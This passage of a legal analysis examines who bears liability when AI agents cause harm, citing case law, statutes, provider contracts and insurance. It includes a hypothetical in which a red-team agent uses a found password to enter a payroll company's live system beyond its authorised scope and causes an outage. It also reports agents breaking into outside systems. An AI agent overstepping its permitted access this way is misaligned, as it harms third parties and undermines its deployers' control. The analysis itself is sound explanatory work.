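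Contracts work in a similar way. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a contract that no person has reviewed. If one of the bank's agents accepts a supplier's terms, the bank is probably bound by them. The bank should therefore use permissions to limit what its agents can buy or accept, rather than rely on an internal rule that the other party won't know about.

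A company that sells AI can be an agent in the legal sense, even though its software can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that the vendor of an AI hiring tool had acted as the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination, and a federal court in California allowed the case to continue. Some providers use contracts to try to rule out this relationship. Loyal Agents surveyed providers' terms and found an express no-agency clause in OpenAI's agreement for businesses. The clause governs what OpenAI and its customer owe each other, but third parties such as job applicants haven't agreed to it.

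### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

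In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over an answer its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

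Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website.

Other courts don't have to follow this decision. The tribunal can hear claims up to C$5,000, according to Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, and it decided this one without an oral hearing. Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms it relied on or explain how its chatbot worked, so a company with better evidence might get a different result. In a message to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

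Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. They seem likely to reject the argument that a chatbot is responsible for itself, since Air Canada gave no legal basis for it. But Moffatt was a customer who received wrong information, so the duty of care was easy to establish. A stranger whose server crashes because of the bank's agent would have more to prove.

### California's AB 316

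A California statute, AB 316, settles part of this question. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

AB 316 removes one defence, that the AI acted autonomously, and leaves the claimant to prove everything else. Defendants may still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and may present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which is closer to what the law does than the bill author's phrase, "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

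If the salary case went to court in California, the bank couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent chose to delete the routine. It could argue that the file failed for some other reason, or that the vendor of the search tool had concealed a defect. It might also argue that nobody could have foreseen such a deletion, but that comes close to the banned defence because it relies on the agent's unpredictability. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish arguments about foreseeability from arguments about autonomy.

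### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states must apply these rules through national law.

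The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The EU corrected the date in May, and some summaries, including one by Product Law Perspective (2026), still give a date that is off by one day. Older products stay under the previous rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. Providers release new models every few months, so many agents could come under the new rules soon.

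Although the directive defines a product broadly, it compensates only harm to natural persons, so a company whose systems go down has no claim of its own. The harm must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. A late salary isn't one of these harms, so the 4,000 unpaid workers couldn't use the directive for the delay alone.

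Suppose instead that the bank offers customers an online vault for private documents, and an agent destroys the family photographs in it. Those customers have lost private data, so they may have a claim if the agent was defective. If the bank bought the agent as a finished product, the vendor is the manufacturer. If the bank built the agent itself, the bank is probably the manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

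The provider could be liable too, if its model is a defective component of the agent. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services, so it may well cover a model that the agent calls over the internet. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured customers can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies can't limit their liability to those customers by contract, or reduce it by showing that a third party, such as an attacker using prompt injection, contributed to the damage.

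Records matter in such a case because a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation can last for ten years.

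By then, the 30 days of prompts under Anthropic's EFS and the six months of logs under the EU AI Act could both be gone. The bank can't keep everything for ten years, because data protection law limits how long it may store personal data. It could keep full records of irreversible actions only. At 30 such actions a day and 250 working days a year, that makes a manageable 75,000 records in ten years. As soon as the bank expects a dispute, it should also stop automatically deleting anything related to that dispute.

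### Lawsuits and a bill in the United States

Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits that could lead to rulings on what agents do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI is contesting the suit, citing its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

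Intent is a central difficulty. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. If a company's agent breaks into a computer without the company's knowledge, the company may not have intended the access. On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents.

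The nonprofit's suit and the bill may not settle how a provider and its customer should divide a loss. OpenAI built and ran the agents in the incidents it has acknowledged, so it had no customer to share the blame with. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go ahead, but the ruling didn't establish that the company was liable.

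### How contracts move the loss

The law decides who owes money to an injured outsider. Contracts then decide how much of it that company can recover from the others. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard terms for business customers, the bank would be in this position:

| Event | Who pays under the standard terms |
|---|---|
| An outsider sues the bank because the model's output infringes a copyright | Anthropic defends the bank and pays the judgment, with exceptions |
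| An outsider sues the bank because its agent deleted data | The bank |
| An outsider sues Anthropic because the bank broke the usage policy | The bank defends Anthropic and pays the judgment, without a cap |
| Anthropic breaches the contract and the bank loses money | Anthropic, up to the bank's fees for the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or data |
| Anthropic suspends the bank's access | The bank bears its own losses |

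The first and third rows describe indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's legal claims. Anthropic's indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, which rarely arise when an agent deletes something. It also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining the model with other companies' technology, which agents routinely do. The bank's indemnity covers claims over its own inputs and breaches of the usage policy.

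Anthropic provides its service "as is" and makes the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs are suitable and whether they need human review. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated terms of one of the biggest AI developers, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Vendors of finished agents often take a similar position. According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, suppliers have an implied duty under UK law to use reasonable care and skill in developing the agent, but this doesn't guarantee accurate results. Suppliers often replace even this duty with a promise to follow good industry practice.

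Buying through a cloud company adds another contract, with that company. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exclude Anthropic's responsibility for the cloud platform and for anything else the cloud company provides. If the platform is at fault, the customer has to rely on the cloud company's terms.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who submits inputs, including a customer's staff and the users of its product. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or limit, suspend or end the customer's access. *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), by the law firm Marks & Clerk, points out that a company with a public chatbot can therefore get into trouble because of its users. The bank's terms for its own customers should prohibit the same uses and allow the bank to cut off a customer's access. The bank won't recover much money under those terms,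 though, because few individual customers could pay a large claim.

The bank also has to check which rules apply to each use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clearer requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. An agent that assesses loans may have to meet conditions that don't apply to one that patches code.

A large customer can try to negotiate. For the bank, the most useful changes would be a higher liability cap for unauthorised actions and security failures, and a cap on the indemnity it gives. It should ask both the model provider and the vendor of its agent software for these. A vendor with few customers may be more willing to accept a high cap, but that only helps if the vendor can pay.

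### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the losses that the contracts leave with the bank, depending on the wording of each policy. Insurers can exclude losses involving AI. An older policy may not mention agents, which can leave the insurer and the customer disagreeing about whether cover against hacking applies when the customer's own agent did the hacking.

The bank should describe a concrete accident to its broker and ask for written answers to these questions:

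- Does any policy exclude losses caused by AI, and how does it define AI?
- Does the cyber policy cover damage that the bank's agent does to another company's systems?
- Does any policy cover money the bank owes only because it promised a provider an indemnity?
- Does cover for business interruption include a provider suspending the bank's access?
- Which controls did the bank declare when it applied, and does it still have them?

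Liability insurance commonly excludes obligations that a company has only because it agreed to them in a contract, and the bank's indemnity to the provider may be one of these. The bank's lawyers should therefore read the insurance policy and the provider's terms together before anyone signs.

### An unauthorised patch at a payroll company

Suppose the bank's red team tests software from its payroll company, which has agreed in writing to a one-week test on a separate copy of its system. The bank runs the test with an agent that a software vendor sells, using Mythos 5.2 under Red Team Access.

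The agent finds a flaw in the test copy. It finds an old support password in one of the bank's configuration files, logs in to the payroll company's live system and patches the flaw there. The patch breaks sign-in, and the service is down for nine hours. The payroll company spends $300,000 on recovery and owes its other customers $900,000. The bank spends $200,000 on emergency work.

Two barriers should have stopped the agent. The vendor's product has a setting that confines agents to approved addresses, but a faulty update had switched it off. The bank's firewall let the connection through because the bank sends salary files to the payroll company every month.

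**The payroll company's claims against the bank** are the strongest. The bank had permission to test only the copy, so it probably breached their agreement when its agent entered the live system. The payroll company can also argue that the bank was negligent, because it left a working password where an agent could read it and never tested whether the firewall blocked this route. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be weaker, since nobody at the bank intended the agent to enter the live system. The bank can respond that the payroll company should have cancelled the old password. If a court puts 25 percent of the fault on the payroll company, the bank owes it $900,000 instead of $1.2 million, unless their contract sets a lower limit.

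**A claim against the vendor** would rest on the faulty update. The payroll company has no contract with the vendor, so it would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care and tested the update carelessly. As a company, it can't use the EU directive.

**A claim against Anthropic** is harder to prove. The payroll company would have to show that Anthropic was careless in building or releasing the model and that this caused the outage. Anthropic would reply that the bank chose the agent's tools and left the password where the agent could reach it. If the claim relates to a use that broke Anthropic's usage policy, the bank must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment against it, except to the extent that the claim arises from causes such as Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law.

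Liability caps limit **the bank's own claims** against the vendor and Anthropic. Suppose the bank paid the vendor $250,000 and Anthropic $400,000 over the past year, and each contract caps liability at the amount paid under it. The bank's total loss is $1.1 million, made up of the $900,000 it owes and the $200,000 it spent.

| Who reimburses the bank | Amount | What the bank still bears |
|---|---|---|
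| Nobody | $0 | $1,100,000 |
| The vendor, up to its cap | $250,000 | $850,000 |
| The vendor and Anthropic, both up to their caps | $650,000 | $450,000 |

The outcome in the last row is unlikely. Anthropic doesn't promise that the model's outputs are correct, and its terms exclude indirect losses, so the bank would first have to identify something Anthropic had failed to do. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects customers to plead gross negligence to get past liability caps. In its example, an agent that should buy ten chairs gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The bank could plead gross negligence against the vendor, but its own untested firewall would weaken the argument.

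The bank has also breached its access terms. Red Team Access covers only systems the bank has authority to test, and nobody had authorised work on the live system. Anthropic can suspend the bank's access if it reasonably believes the bank has broken the usage policy, and Anthropic is not liable for the consequences. All 62 testers might then lose the model while the bank is still helping to repair the outage. Before signing, the lawyers should check whether a breach of the programme's conditions also counts as a breach of the usage policy or the service-specific terms, since either would trigger the indemnity.

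In the first hour, the bank should call the payroll company, stop the agent and preserve the records. An early call could shorten the outage and so reduce the loss, whoever pays for it.

### The dispute over who should bear the loss

Those who would hold deployers liable usually argue that deployers decide what an agent can reach. In the payroll case, the bank could have deleted the password or closed the firewall, while Anthropic could not have known that either existed. A deployer also benefits from the agent's work and is easier for a victim to identify than a chain of software companies. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that responsibility will fall on those who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. He points to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

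A deployer can't retrain a model. Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials and files far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox tests, and that change came from the provider. A provider can also make an improvement once for all its customers. If its liability to each customer is capped at a year's fees, it has less financial reason to prevent a million-dollar accident, although it still has to consider its reputation and its regulators.

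One way to divide liability between an agent's provider and the organisations that deploy it is to place it on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a provider with 2,000 customers could prevent most accidents of this kind by spending $10 million. If each customer could get the same protection by spending $2,000 on a tighter firewall, the total would be $4 million, and the deployers should be liable. If it cost each customer $20,000, the total would be $40 million, and the provider should be liable. In practice, nobody knows these figures in advance, and some customers will never tighten their firewalls, whatever the law requires.

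Lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between those who build AI and those who use it. AB 316 applies to those who develop, modify or use AI, and the Hawley–Murphy bill covers both builders and operators. The EU directive can make several companies liable for the same damage. Victims benefit because they don't have to find out which layer of software failed before they sue. But everyone involved may end up in court over one accident, with legal costs that small vendors can't afford. Providers might respond by raising prices or approving fewer customers.

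Contracts can also shift the cost of shared liability from one company to another. If a court holds the bank and the provider equally responsible, the bank may still have to pay the provider's half because it agreed to indemnify the provider. The EU directive protects the injured person from such clauses, but it largely leaves the companies free to divide the cost among themselves. A rule meant to give providers a reason to be careful would then mostly affect their customers.

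For ordinary accidents, it is probably best to let the outsider recover the full loss from the deployer, and to let the deployer recover a fair share from a vendor or provider whose product failed. In the payroll case, a court might find the vendor half responsible for the bank's $1.1 million loss because of its update. The vendor's fair share would then be $550,000, more than twice its cap.

That arrangement works less well when a deployer has taken every reasonable precaution and the agent still escapes. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. The case for making the provider pay would be much stronger if the bank had deleted the password, tested the firewall and limited the agent to the test copy, and the model had still escaped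 through an unknown flaw. To make that case, the bank would need records showing that all three controls were working on the day.
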